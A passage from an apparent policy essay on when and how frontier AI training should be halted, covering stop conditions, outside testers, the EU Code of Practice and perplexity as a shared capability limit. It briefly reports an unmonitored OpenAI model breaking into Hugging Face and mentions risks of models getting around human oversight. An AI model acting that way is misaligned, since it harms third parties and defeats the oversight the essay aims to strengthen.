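Unfinished models are also hard to test, because a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools may score low even though it has most of the relevant knowledge. A few more days of training could enable it to use that knowledge. The 2023 draft's solution was to train a copy of the model specifically for the dangerous ability and test the copy. Developers also can't assume that an early version is harmless. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

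The rule must also state which work must stop. In August 2026, "paused" could mean that OpenAI had stopped one large run, reinforcement learning on certain models, or only the work that lacked proper security. A halt that allows small experiments lets researchers study the problem, but they could also use those experiments to prepare a better run for when the halt ends.

Someone must have the authority to halt training, and outsiders should know who. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a good model because it names the teams, sets a deadline and makes a pause the default if they can't agree. A training halt might allow two weeks instead of 30 minutes. It would also need a more definite condition for restarting than confidence. OpenAI took a step towards this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, where it argued that developers should have to produce structured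 safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, although OpenAI treats full safety cases, the rigorous arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

Finally, tests become outdated, and a developer could escape a halt by replacing an old test with a harder one. A simple safeguard is to keep the written threshold unchanged and run both tests on the same older models. If a model that reached the old cutoff stays below the new one, the developer has to explain why the earlier result was wrong. The developer should also publish the new cutoff before testing its next model, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it chose the cutoff to suit the score.

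### When the developer designs the test

A company that designs the test for halting its own training has a strong interest in the result. A long halt would cost OpenAI far more than securing its research environments, which it wrote had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", or its new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

Pressure to continue a run can affect the result without anyone cheating. Evaluators choose the token budget, the number of attempts and the prompts, decide whether a refusal counts as a success, and mark the borderline answers. Suppose each of these five choices moves the score by 3 points and could reasonably go either way. If tired staff with a launch date settle all five in the direction that lets the run continue, the score drops by 15 points. The same pressure affects how committee members read ambiguous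 evidence, which includes most of the evidence on biological weapons.

Outside testers would solve part of this problem. They could commit to those choices before seeing a score, repeat the developer's tests and publish results that the developer would rather leave out. They also wouldn't lose a product if the model reached the cutoff. But they wouldn't know any better than the developer what a score means for a novice in a laboratory, since they have the same incomplete trials to work from. They may also depend on the developer for access, time and future contracts. Anthropic promises that its external reviewers will be free of major conflicts of interest, but Anthropic appoints them. It would be better if a regulator or an industry body chose the testers, and if the testers could examine unfinished models as well as release candidates.

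The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability for each major risk, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also allow a safety margin and explain how the tiers show whether a risk is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, they must fix the problem before going further with the model.

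This comes close to a halt rule on paper, but the developer still writes the tiers, and a measurable tier may not be set at a sensible level. Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, so the change to its voluntary policy did not remove them. Coverage of unfinished models is also a problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the European rules and a similar Californian law, applies its risk assessments to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. On that wording, OpenAI wouldn't normally use this framework to assess what weapons information a half-trained model can provide.

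### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. A developer could exceed a limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier.

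Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually quote its logarithm, also called the loss, which is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. OpenAI measures the loss on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The first two columns below come from Pachocki's essay, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises it. The third converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

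| Model | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what modern models can do comes from prediction. He proposes that developers not cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

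Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss doesn't gradually loosen as algorithms improve. Developers can also measure loss throughout pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so they don't have to wait for tests with experts or novices, or for a finished product.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the raw pretrained model, so it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. His figures illustrate how much that leaves out. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss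 of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that the later o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss. A limit just below 0.904 would have allowed all three models.

A cap on loss alone would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Developers could also find better training methods while the limit was in place, and progress might then jump when it was lifted.

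In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this loophole using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap would slow progress substantially without halting it, and a year's worth of progress would take nearly two years. Ivanov acknowledges that the real slowdown could well be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

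Different companies' figures are also hard to compare. Each measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Even on the same text, loss per token depends on how a company splits words into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

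The token problem is easy to solve by dividing the total by the number of characters. Agreeing on the text is harder. A public text could end up in the training data and make a model look better than it is. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could pretrain on less material similar to the test text, so that its model does worse on it. A neutral organisation could keep a varied set of texts secret and run every company's models on it, but it would need access to unreleased models.

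A low loss doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their knowledge of virology if one developer had removed that material from the training data. Loss is therefore better used to trigger dangerous-capability tests than to replace them. For example, a rule might require every developer to pause training at a loss of 0.70 and complete a set of tests before continuing, with separate checkpoints for reinforcement learning.

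Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post goes further on checking by including independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Such evaluators could measure the loss and run the other tests before training ended, but the companies or their governments would still have to agree on the limit.
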